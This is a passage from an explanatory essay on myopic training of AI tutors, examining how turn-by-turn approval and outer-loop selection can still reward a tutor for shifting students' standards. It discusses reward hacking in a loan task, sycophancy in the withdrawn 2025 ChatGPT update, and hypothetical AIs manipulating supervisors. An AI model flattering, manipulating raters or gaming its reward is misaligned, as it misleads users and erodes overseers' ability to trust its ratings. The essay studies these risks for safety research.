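According to Lindner, the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences is nearly MONA already, because developers typically optimise a single response. A system that scores every turn separately does not necessarily have the same protection. A discount factor of zero stops training from adding later ratings to an explanation's score, but it does not remove the influence of later events on the rating itself.

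For example, a developer might wait until the end of the session and then ask the student to rate each explanation separately. In the two-criteria model, she rates them all by her final standard. If the first explanation was an analogy, her weight on vividness is at least 0.7 by then, whatever came afterwards, so she rates that analogy at least 0.72. If the first explanation was a derivation, she rates it at most 0.64. The analogy therefore gets the higher rating for turn one even if her weight on vividness started at 0.4, although training credits each explanation only with its own rating.

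Developers have good reason to want late ratings, because by the end of the session the student knows whether the derivation helped her with the next problem. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of an action's consequences before they judge it. They would rather keep outcomes out of the ratings and deal with sycophancy by other means.

Whole conversations can bring the later ratings back too, if a developer uses them as training examples. Suppose the developer collects many conversations, keeps the ones with the highest total approval and trains the model to imitate them. The three analogies have a total of 2.16 and the three derivations 1.92, so the model learns to imitate the analogies, including the first. (Choosing among finished versions of a tutor by their total approval has a similar effect.)

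A small programming decision can have the same effect. If the developer keeps only the explanations that students approved, but trains the model on the whole transcript up to each one, the model also learns to produce what it wrote on earlier turns. An approval on turn three then makes the model more likely to use the analogy from turn one. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues split every recorded episode into single steps before computing the update.

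The least obvious leak comes from trying to make turn-level scores reflect long-term value. With non-myopic approval, a teacher could award extra points for a difficult derivation that will be useful next week. This limits the system to learning steps whose value someone can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have taught the Go program AlphaGo its 37th move against Lee Sedol, which baffled the experts watching. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, since strong players took the move seriously once they saw it.

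Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to make such an estimate, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The second column below applies them to tutoring.

| How the overseer estimates a step's future value | What this could mean for a tutor |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally after this step | A teacher asks whether she could build the rest of her own lesson on this explanation |
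| Predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on | A teacher judges whether the explanation will help in a conversation she hasn't seen |
| Asks a better predictor | A prediction market forecasts how the student will do |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | A teacher takes over the lesson with a simulated student |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | The tutor continues the lesson with a simulated student |
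| Lets the AI finish the task for real | The tutor continues with the real student, and her later ratings count towards this explanation |

The last of these amounts to full-conversation training. The simulated versions look safer, since the system being trained never gets credit for its own later actions. Farquhar and colleagues tested one in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of Gemini read each summary and make the decision, then used the score for that decision as their approval of the summary. Although they still trained the model one step at a time, it went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because it was rewarded when the tone swayed the frozen copy's decision.

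A simulated student would be the natural equivalent in tutoring. Scarlatos and colleagues used a version of this that looked one turn ahead, training a tutor on the predicted chance that the student's next reply would be correct. Such a tutor could learn to ask questions that the simulated student can easily answer. If a developer instead simulated the student's later approvals, the tutor could learn to give explanations that make the simulated student less demanding.

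Better predictions wouldn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer perfectly predicts the reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect, MONA finds a policy that is optimal over the whole task. They offer this as evidence that short-sighted training needn't limit a system's ability. But suppose the reward is the student's own approval. At *w* = 0.4, the analogy gets 0.54 for the first turn and 1.62 for the approvals it makes possible later, a total of 2.16. The derivation gets 0.64 and 1.28, a total of 1.92. These are the same sums that turn-by-turn scoring was supposed to exclude.

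A teacher who awards the extra points therefore has to predict how much the student will learn, or some other worthwhile outcome, and ignore how pleased the student will be.

### Semi-myopia

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a more general objection in 2020, and Filan put it to Lindner. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor scores each paragraph by whether it will lead to a bestseller. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If the AI is heading towards a book full of persuasive pro-AI propaganda, the supervisor may imagine the propaganda, fall for it and approve the first paragraph. The AI then gets a reward for starting a long manipulation, even though training never passed a reward from one paragraph to another.

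The example reflects a dilemma. If a supervisor can foresee the AI's later output in detail, that output can mislead them before the AI produces it. But without that foresight, they may be unable to tell which first steps lead somewhere useful, and so can't train a system to do anything very ambitious.

Lindner agreed that a manipulative policy might be the best one under this kind of scoring. He doubted that training would find it, because the story assumes an AI already planning to manipulate people. Filan answered with a story that needs no plan, in which an AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves its supervisor slightly woozy and contented. The supervisor expects to give it a thumbs-up later, takes this as a good sign and gives one now. The next batch is a little stronger. Lindner couldn't say why this wouldn't happen, and attributed the problem to the later reward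 leaking into the approval.

Filan suggested that the danger depends on how much the supervisor can foresee. A supervisor who doesn't foresee the high rating won't reward the steps that lead to it, and one who foresees both the rating and the bad way it would come about will disapprove. The risk comes from a supervisor who foresees the rating but misses what is wrong with it. Lindner thought this case was less likely than the other two.

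The probability student probably can't predict how she will judge the tutor's fourth explanation, so her rating of the first can hardly take that judgment into account. Her inexperience makes her easy to influence, but it also keeps her future approval from affecting her present ratings. A developer who replaced her ratings with an expert forecast of student satisfaction would lose this protection, because the forecaster could correctly predict that analogies lead to happy students without noticing why.

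One of Ngo's critics argued that myopic training could still take consequences into account. The supervisor could watch the whole sequence of actions and then approve or disapprove of each one separately. Ngo replied that this would remove the protection against manipulation. If the first ten actions lead the supervisor to be far too impressed by the eleventh, she will look back and approve of all ten, just as if training had passed the reward back to them. He later called this *semi-myopia*, because the training algorithm is still short-sighted but the evaluation isn't.

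The critic conceded that anyone worried about manipulation over ten actions shouldn't wait ten actions before evaluating them. But rewards can go wrong in other ways too. In a well-known case, an AI in a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging its actions one at a time would have disapproved of the circling, even if they judged them after the whole race. The critic argued more broadly that small mistakes in approving single actions are much less likely to encourage a disaster than small mistakes in a reward that a system maximises over a long period.

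Ngo accepted that semi-myopia recovers some of what short-sighted training loses but gives more room for manipulation. He gave the example of an AI that sends an email. A supervisor judging the email immediately has to guess how the recipient will react, while one who waits can read the reply.

For tutoring, Ngo's worry seems more important than the example of the circling boat. A tutor's explanations can change what a student wants from an explanation, whereas the boat's circling doesn't change what anyone wants from a race. By the time the student looks back on the session at the end of the hour, the tutor has had the whole hour to influence her.

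She could instead wait only until she has tried the derivation on a new problem, and rate it before reading anything else from the tutor. She would know more about whether it worked, and no later explanation could have affected her judgment. This wouldn't help with an analogy that has already raised her weight on vividness to 0.7, unless the problem shows her what the analogy left out.

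## How a tutor can change its own audience

A developer who trains a tutor one turn at a time will probably also compare several finished versions, release the one that students like best, and later retrain it on new ratings. Even if each training update optimises only for the current turn, these other steps can still favour a tutor that makes its students easier to please.

Krueger and colleagues call the underlying process *auto-induced distributional shift* (ADS), a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. Suppose a program learns to predict car crashes in summer. Winter snow will change its inputs, but this isn't ADS because the program didn't cause the snow. If the program's warnings make drivers crash less often, it has changed its own inputs, and this is a beneficial case of ADS. A tutor's inputs are its students and what they write, so most good teaching involves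 ADS too.

A tutor's audience can change in two ways. *Covariate shift* is a change in who the students are, and *concept shift* is a change in how a given student responds. In the two-criteria model, a group of students, half with a starting weight of 0.4 on vividness and half with 0.7, gave opening analogies an average approval of 0.63. If the students at 0.4 get frustrated and leave, the average rises to 0.72, although no student has changed her mind. Drift in a student's standards is a kind of concept shift, and a developer who looks only at average approval can't tell it from a change in who is still using the tutor.

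### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way.

For the student who starts at 0.4, analogies score higher in total than derivations over three turns, so the tutor has an incentive to change her standard. Turn-myopic training hides this incentive because the derivation scores higher on the first turn. Full-conversation training reveals it, but the tutor might still not act on it, for example because it has had too few conversations to learn from.

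It is hard to tell from a tutor's behaviour whether its training revealed an incentive to change the student's standard. A turn-myopic tutor also gives analogies to the student who starts at 0.6, and her standard drifts although training never revealed such an incentive. A tutor that causes no drift may just be too badly trained to pursue an incentive that training did reveal. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a system should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

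### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. In Krueger and colleagues' version, a single agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
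| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the reward on the current step and subtracts a whole point on the next one. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The agent can't see its previous move, and its policy is one number, the probability that it defects.

The names "cooperate" and "defect" are misleading here, because the researchers wanted agents to defect, and an agent passes the test if it does. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now to put itself in a better position later, as a tutor does when it gives the student at 0.4 an analogy.

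Krueger and colleagues first trained agents using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a discount factor of zero. These agents almost always passed, as expected from the earlier derivation.

The next experiment added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the agents with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each agent learns. Each agent still trained with a discount factor of zero and the same rewards as before, and the outer loop ranked agents only by their reward on the last step of the interval. Even so, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate.

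Failure was more common with larger populations (sizes ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents) and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. A second test, in which a program could make one quantity easier to predict by mispredicting another, gave similar results.

### How the later rewards get back in

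One explanation is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period than the agents do. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise an agent's total reward over the whole interval. Agents learned to cooperate when the interval was longer than one step, but not when it was one step. The total over a longer interval includes the benefits of earlier cooperation, so the outer loop can reward an agent for those benefits even though the agent's own training can't.

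This can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training also produced cooperation with an interval of one step, when the outer loop was comparing agents on a single reward. An example adapted from the paper shows how this could happen. Five agents are cooperating and getting 0 each. One switches to defection, gets 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over one of the others. On the next step the new copy gets 1/2, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector gets −1/2. One step later both defectors get −1/2. The three cooperators are still getting 0, so the outer loop starts to replace defectors with cooperators.

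An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and that earlier cooperation raises its current reward. A single reward therefore carries information about the longer-term effects of the agent's policy.

Krueger and colleagues also found this effect without any outer loop, using an algorithm called Q-learning, again with a discount factor of zero. The agent keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each move and usually makes the move with the higher average, though it sometimes picks one at random. If its previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect. But the agent tends to repeat its previous move, so in a long run of cooperation it mostly gets 0. If the average for defection becomes higher, the agent begins a run of defection and mostly gets −1/2,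 which lowers that average again.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, with both averages close to −0.07. It still did so in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But the researchers had to start the agent with an invented memory of being punished for defecting and a first step that followed cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. So the result is poor evidence that Q-learning usually fails, but it shows that setting the discount factor to zero isn't always enough.

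### Choosing a tutor by its approval

Suppose a developer has finished two tutors, one that always gives analogies and one that always gives derivations. The developer runs an *A/B test*, assigning each student at random to one of the tutors. Every student starts at 0.4 and has a three-turn conversation.

| What the developer compares | Analogy tutor | Derivation tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on the first turn | 0.54 | 0.64 |
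| Average approval over all turns | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Approval on the last turn | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Average score by the student's starting standard | 0.54 | 0.64 |

A developer who chooses by average approval will pick the analogy tutor, whose lead comes entirely from the drift it causes. Every rating in the comparison measures approval of a single turn, and during training no explanation got credit for approval of later turns.

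Both of the mechanisms in the prisoner's dilemma are at work. Averaging over the conversation lengthens the period over which the developer is selecting. But suppose the developer instead collects one rating per student, from a randomly chosen turn. The expected scores are still 0.72 and 0.64, because a student who rates the analogy tutor's third explanation has already read two of its analogies. (Context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment, is meant to break this link.)

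Comparing only first turns would favour the derivation tutor, as long as the students were new to both tutors and rated by the standard they had before reading. But first turns leave out most of what a tutor does, such as noticing a misunderstanding and coming back to it.

The same test could also lead a developer to abandon turn-myopic training. Suppose the tutor knows that its students start at 0.4. If the developer tries both training methods and keeps the one with the higher average approval, they will choose full-conversation training, which averages 0.72 compared with 0.64 for turn-myopic training.

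### Simulated news readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever the site showed a reader an article in the top position, readers of that type became more interested in similar articles. Readers who liked the top article became more likely to return, while those who didn't became less likely. The simulation therefore included both concept shift and covariate shift, and the researchers wanted to know whether an outer loop would increase them.

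Researchers trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with and without population-based training, and repeated the experiment 20 times. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more in total. In many runs, a single type of reader dominated the site's audience after a few hundred steps.

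Faster learning could explain some of this, because a recommender that predicts well may also change its readers more. When Krueger and colleagues compared equally accurate recommenders, the outer loop was associated with more change above 60% accuracy and less change below it.

The results also held only if the mix of readers changed faster than their interests did. The researchers suspect that when interests change too quickly, the outer loop has less opportunity to exploit the change. A tutoring service could easily fall outside the conditions in which the simulation produced the effect, because students may come and go over months, while their judging standards would drift within an hour.

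A recommender can also shift its users' tastes without an outer loop. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes could move around a circle. In some parts of the circle, users chose more predictably and were easier to keep engaged. A recommender trained on long-term engagement moved most of the users into one such region. A myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but much less.

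The long-term recommender got total engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the myopic one. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by the users' original tastes, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the myopic one got 1.99. Myopic training therefore reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A company that chose between the two by engagement would pick the long-term recommender, which changed its users more.

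Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a far-sighted system would gain by changing people's tastes, and they acknowledge that real settings may not all be like this. They also say nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders influence people in this unwanted way.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 is a real case of outer-loop selection. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then tried these on some of its users, who preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

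The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that the HH update felt off. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers had doubts and that it released the update anyway because users who tried it had responded well. Its A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

Thumbs ratings had also been used as a reward in training, where each rating applied to a single response. But whether someone comes back tomorrow depends on today's whole conversation, and perhaps on last week's. When OpenAI used return visits to help choose a version, it was selecting for effects over days, regardless of the time horizon used in training. If a version had made people easier to please, that could have improved its A/B test results.

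Neither account shows that HH won by changing users' standards. It could have won through flattery alone. Many users also complained as soon as the update came out, which suggests the audience had not become less demanding. The case is good evidence that a company will put user approval and return visits ahead of its own experts' judgment, but much weaker evidence that doing so selects for drift in users' standards.

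OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That makes sense if people enjoy flattery at first but later tire of it. But a tutor can also raise long-term satisfaction by lowering a student's standards, so this remedy could make drift worse.

### Retraining on students who have already changed

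A developer will probably retrain the tutor periodically on recent ratings, which come from students whom earlier versions have taught. Researchers call this kind of loop *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that alters what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation app that causes a traffic jam on the route it recommends as fastest.

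*Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining it on that data changes nothing. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. It also shows that a stable model need not be the best one available.

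The two-criteria model has two stable points if students keep their standards from one conversation to the next. A tutor that gives derivations leaves its students at 0.4, where they still prefer derivations, so turn-myopic retraining keeps the derivations. A tutor that gives analogies moves its students to 1.0, where they strongly prefer analogies, so retraining keeps the analogies. The analogy tutor gets higher average approval, but the derivation tutor is better by the students' original standard.

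A tutor's current students may also react differently from new ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's effects on the people it learns from, such as an app's existing users, from its effects on everyone who might use it. In the worst case, the first group makes the system's predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. The analogy tutor could have a milder form of this problem, because its current students rate analogies 0.90 while a new student at 0.4 would rate her first one only 0.54.

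Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which both the system and its users change in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, a model generates several outputs, users tend to choose the ones closest to their tastes, and the developer trains the next model on those choices. The users' tastes then move a little towards the new model's average output. The researchers prove that if the developer trains only on these choices, any kind of output can eventually crowd out all the others if it starts with a large enough advantage.

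One experiment tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users started out preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. But when 90% of each round's training data came from a fixed, balanced set of real images, the mix stayed close to even whichever preference the users started with.

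The experiment is only a partial analogy for drifting standards, because the simulated users preferred one kind of picture from the start and their tastes moved just 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. The generator would probably have come to produce mostly aeroplanes even if their tastes had stayed fixed. The experiment does show how quickly repeated selection can amplify a preference, and how much outside data it may take to stop this. Even when half the data came from the balanced set, the four kinds of image that the researchers most wanted to protect fell from 10% each to between about 6% and 8%. For a tutor, the outside data might be explanations that teachers chose without looking at students' approvals.

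Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a reason for more optimism. Suppose the time people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality, which the platform can't affect, and partly on the platform's own prediction, because the platform gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place. In Hardt's basic model, each round of retraining gives:

new prediction = (*s* + *β* × old prediction) / (1 + *δ*)

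Here *s* is the stable part of the outcome, *β* is the strength of the platform's influence, and *δ* is a penalty on large predictions. If *β* is 2 and there is no penalty, an initial error doubles every round. If the penalty is 4, the error shrinks to two-fifths of its previous size every round. The predictions then settle at *s* / (1 + *δ* − *β*). They rank the videos correctly by quality, even though the platform's influence may be much stronger than the effect of quality.

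Approval of explanations may contain a stable part too, since few students would keep approving of explanations that left them unable to do their homework. But the ranking is reliable only if the tutor's influence on approval is the same for every kind of explanation. Suppose the stable part is 0.54 for analogies and 0.64 for derivations, and the tutor influences approval only of analogies, with a *β* of 0.5. Without a penalty, the prediction settles at 1.08 for analogies and 0.64 for derivations. Derivations rank higher only if the penalty is more than 2.2. Hardt also assumes that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data, but a tutor that has stopped writing derivations will get no more ratings of them.

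*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) suggests that ignoring one's influence on a judge can itself be the problem. It studies language models trained on scores from a *reward model*, a program that predicts human ratings. Developers periodically retrain the reward model on ratings of the language model's newest answers, but they usually update the language model as if the reward model were fixed. The language model then learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining on the resulting answers can entrench them. Making each update account for its effect on the next reward model prevented this in tests that included Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

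The apparent argument against myopic training depends on the judge in these experiments, which was a program with a right answer to learn, namely what people really prefer. A far-sighted system gains less from a judge's mistake if retraining will correct it. A student has no such right answer for what she should want from an explanation. If a tutor's training accounted for how it changes her standard, but still rewarded her approval, the tutor would have the same incentive to change her standard as one trained on full conversations.

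### Is ordinary selection strong enough?

A sceptic could still doubt that this matters in practice. Population-based training failed most often with large populations and very frequent selection. A company that compares a handful of tutors a few times a year is selecting from far fewer candidates, far less often. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, although each combined many smaller changes that OpenAI had often tested separately. Versions of a tutor also differ in accuracy, speed and tone, which may affect approval much more than any drift does.

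A rough calculation supports some of this doubt. Suppose a developer picks the version with the highest approval out of five, and the correlation between a version's approval and its tendency to cause drift is 0.2. If both are normally distributed, the chosen version's tendency to cause drift will on average be only about 0.23 standard deviations above the mean. Five such rounds could add up to more than one standard deviation, but only if each new set of candidates built on the last winner and varied as much as the first set did.

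Noise is less of an obstacle, at least for a large service. Suppose 72% of one tutor's students approve of it and 64% of the other's do. With one rating per student, a developer needs about 530 students per tutor for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A difference a tenth as large requires about 56,000 students per tutor. A school has too few students for that test, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the update.

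The calculation about five versions also assumes that they differ at random, as agents in population-based training largely do. But engineers write new versions on purpose, often because they expect people to like them. An engineer who notices that students enjoy everyday comparisons might add an instruction to use one in every explanation. The habit then doesn't have to build up over many rounds of selection. One of the two versions in the next A/B test already has it, and that single test may be enough to put it in front of every student.

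Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with language-model tutors. Giving such a model the prisoner's dilemma wouldn't answer the question, because its training data includes a great deal of writing about the game, and it might cooperate by imitating that writing. The case for outer-loop selection of drift therefore rests on small artificial agents, simulated readers, arithmetic, and one well-documented episode in which a company's selection for approval produced flattery.

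## How shared parameters carry a style from late turns to early ones

A tutor can also learn to cause drift within a single training run, without an outer loop choosing between versions. The tutor uses the same weights to write its explanation on every turn. If the probability student has come to like analogies by turn three and approves of one, the update makes analogies more likely on that turn. It may also make them more likely on turn one, when a new student doesn't yet prefer them and her standard can still shift.

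Farquhar and colleagues write the myopic objective as a separate choice in each state, where the best action is the one with the highest reward in that state. A tutor that could choose separately in every state would use what it learned on turn three only on turn three. But a language model has to generalise from its training conversations to new ones, so what it learns in one state can affect its choices in others.

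### One probability for every turn

Suppose the spread is complete in the two-criteria model, so that the tutor uses an analogy with the same probability *p* on all three turns, and a derivation otherwise. As before, the student's weight on vividness, *w*, starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.3 with each analogy, and she rates an analogy higher than a derivation by *w* − 0.5.

| Turn | Her average weight | Analogy's average advantage | Advantage if *p* = 0.5 |
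|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.4 + 0.3*p* | 0.3*p* − 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.4 + 0.6*p* | 0.6*p* − 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | 0.9*p* − 0.3 | 0.15 |

Turn-myopic training changes *p* on each turn in proportion to that turn's advantage. Over the conversation, the expected update is proportional to:

*p*(1 − *p*)(0.9*p* − 0.3)

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks to zero as the tutor becomes certain to use one kind of explanation, because training then has nothing to compare it with. The last factor sets the direction. If *p* starts above 1/3, training moves the tutor to all analogies, and if it starts below 1/3, to all derivations. (The starting value depends on the tutor's earlier training.)

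A tutor that uses analogies half the time at the start of training ends up opening conversations with one, although the student would have rated a derivation higher on that turn. Training rewards analogies on later turns, and because all turns share the same probability of using an analogy, this also makes one more likely on the first turn.

Full-conversation training of the same tutor maximises her expected total approval, which is 1.92 − 0.66*p* + 0.9*p*². This falls until *p* is about 0.37 and then rises, so training increases the use of analogies only if *p* starts above that value. In this case, myopic training leads to drift from a slightly wider range of starting points.

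A tutor that starts at 0.35 sends analogies 35% of the time and derivations 65%. If the student's weight on vividness rises by 0.1, she rates analogies 0.06 higher and derivations 0.04 lower. Because the tutor still sends mostly derivations, this drift slightly lowers its average approval. Full-conversation training takes the loss into account and moves the tutor to derivations, while turn-myopic training leaves it out and moves the tutor to analogies.

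The myopic tutor then finishes with more total approval than the tutor trained on full conversations (2.16 against 1.92), although its analogies are worth less by the student's original standard. This can happen because full-conversation training follows the gradient from its starting point and may settle on the lower of two local maxima.

This model is an illustration, not evidence that real tutors behave this way, and its result depends on the numbers chosen. If each analogy added only 0.1 to her weight, a three-turn conversation would never tip towards analogies. A seven-turn conversation would tip at 1/3 again, because the small changes would have more turns to add up.

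The problem is more general, though. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, study a common form of policy-gradient update that becomes turn-myopic training when the discount factor is zero. In one of their examples, an agent must choose actions with the same probabilities in every state. One action is better on the first step, worse by twice as much on the second, and then leads to a reward of 100. Always choosing it would earn 99 in total. With a discount factor of zero, the second step outweighs the first, and training drives the agent towards the other action, which earns −99, the worst possible total. The agent also gets the worst possible reward on the first step.

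Nota and Thomas built the example to fail, but they argue that sharing a policy between states is realistic because it happens reliably when an agent can't fully observe its state or uses a function approximator, such as a neural network, to choose its actions. Both are true of an AI tutor. They also prove that this kind of update need not follow the slope of any score, so a developer can't assume that turn-myopic training is improving the tutor by some overall measure.

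### When the effect disappears

If the tutor now has a separate probability for each turn, training keeps lowering the probability of an opening analogy, because a student at 0.4 always prefers the derivation on turn one. Once that probability is below 1/3, analogies lose their advantage on turn two as well. Once the analogy probabilities for the first two turns add up to less than 1/3, analogies lose their advantage on turn three. The tutor eventually gives derivations throughout, and the student's standard does not change.

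The tutor has to distinguish students as well as turns. Otherwise it may open with an analogy for everyone, as it did with the mixed group of students whose weights were 0.4 and 0.7. A tutor given each student's weight wouldn't need the turn number.

Real tutors probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each turn has its own probability of using an analogy, starting at 0.5, and a fixed share of every turn's update carries over to the other turns. Analogies have a combined advantage of 0.25 on turns two and three and a disadvantage of 0.10 on turn one, so they will at first become more common on turn one if more than 40% of each update carries over.

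In the model, this increase is temporary unless the carry-over is complete. Once the tutor almost always uses analogies on later turns, the updates from those turns become very small, while the updates from turn one keep favouring derivations. Long enough training would remove the opening analogy, but a developer may stop training and release the tutor before then.

### What the tutor can see

One good objection to complete sharing, at least for short conversations, is that a language model takes the conversation so far as input. It can easily distinguish an empty transcript from one with two explanations, and it can identify how many analogies it has already used. In the drift model, this information is enough to work out how far the student's weight has moved.

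The standard a student brings with her is harder to see. Suppose again that half the students start at 0.4 and half at 0.7, and treat each rating as the probability that the student presses "approve". If a student approves an opening analogy, the probability that she started at 0.7 rises only from 50% to 57%. Her words may reveal more, for example if she asks to see the steps. But the approval may go only to the training program and never appear in the text the tutor reads.

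Returning students create another difficulty, because the tutor sees the same empty transcript for a student who has already reached a weight of 1.0 as for a beginner at 0.4. If more than one in six conversations start with such a returning student, turn-myopic training favours an opening analogy for everyone, even beginners. A sufficiently detailed record of earlier sessions would help. Long conversations can cause the same problem if the software shortens them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTPO* that different histories can look identical to a model after truncation or summarising, and that the best policy it can then learn may be worse than one based on the full history.

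A tutor may also have the information and make little use of it. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), Adak, Hazra and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Only 20 included an explicit estimate of the learner's state, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. They warn that even then, the estimate may have little influence on the tutor's choices. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025) found that Llama 3 and GPT-4o struggled to respond to students' errors and to the skills being taught. Those models are old, and current ones probably do better.

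A more recent experiment shows what training can do when a model isn't given the information it should adapt to. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro short descriptions of 2,000 imaginary learners and asked it to plan five activities for each. They scored each decision separately, from −1 to 1, by how well it suited the learner. The model's choices scored 0.04 to 0.20 points higher than random ones, depending on the kind of decision. They then fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on the choices that would score best.

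The average score rose, but 31 trained educators preferred the original plans. On the 30 cases that the researchers had most wanted to correct, the educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. For all 200 new learners in a further test, the fine-tuned model repeated the same choices through all five activities. This doesn't show that learning had spread from one activity to another, because the training examples contained the same repetition. (The metric assumed that the learner stayed the same throughout, so repeating the best choice earned the highest score.)

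When choosing the type of thinking task, the fine-tuned model gave all 200 learners "iterative practice", whereas before training it had used four different options. The right choice depended partly on the learner's progress, which neither the language models nor a simple text classifier could reliably infer from the descriptions. Across the five kinds of decision, the model kept more variety where the relevant facts about the learner were easier to infer from the text (rank correlation 0.95).

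The researchers added this analysis afterwards, and it uses only five points. The educators may also have disapproved partly of the model's stock descriptions, which no longer mentioned the learner. Still, the loss of variety fits the shared-probability model, in which training tends to make a tutor give two students the same explanation if it can't tell them apart. A student's judging standard may be at least as hard to detect as her stage of learning.

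### Does learning spread between turns?

Experiments on multi-turn training have mostly tested whether problem-solving skill carries from one turn to another, not whether a teaching style does. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve maths problems in a single turn, then told it to try again whenever it was wrong. On about 70% of the problems it failed, it gave the same answer five times. What it had learned in single-turn training persisted on later turns, even though the conversation showed that the answer was wrong. Training that included requests to try again improved its success over several turns by up to 14% and preserved its single-turn performance, so the model could learn to use the conversation history.

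Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) more closely tested the direction that matters for drift, from late turns to early ones, in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small model on maths conversations in which it could retry after a wrong answer, and in one version they updated it only on its last response. That version did about as well as a model trained on single turns when it had up to eight tries in one conversation, but clearly worse when it had eight separate first attempts. Its training on later turns seems to have carried over only partly to first attempts. The test isn't clean, because a correct first answer was also the conversation's last response, so the training included some first turns.

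Other work suggests that models don't treat all turns alike. *TurnWise* (2026) concludes that multi-turn ability is distinct from what single-turn tests measure. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) improved a model's multi-turn performance while preserving its single-turn performance. These results count against complete sharing, though a model's explanations on turn one could still change in style while its accuracy there stayed the same.

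Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then used both on unrelated questions. When they repeated the training with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and tested the model without it, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, which reduced the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

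If the same holds for tutoring, a student's request for "another comparison like that" on turn three could help limit how far the update spreads, because it already explains the analogy. If nothing in the transcript explains why the student now likes analogies, training may make the tutor use them more in general. This is only an inference, since Tan and colleagues trained the model to imitate examples, not to earn rewards, and tested for spread between topics instead of turns.

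### Policy gradients and fine-tuning on approved turns

A developer can also keep only the explanations that students approved and fine-tune the tutor to imitate them. In the standard version of this method, *rejection sampling*, a reward model picks the best responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used but least documented methods of its kind.

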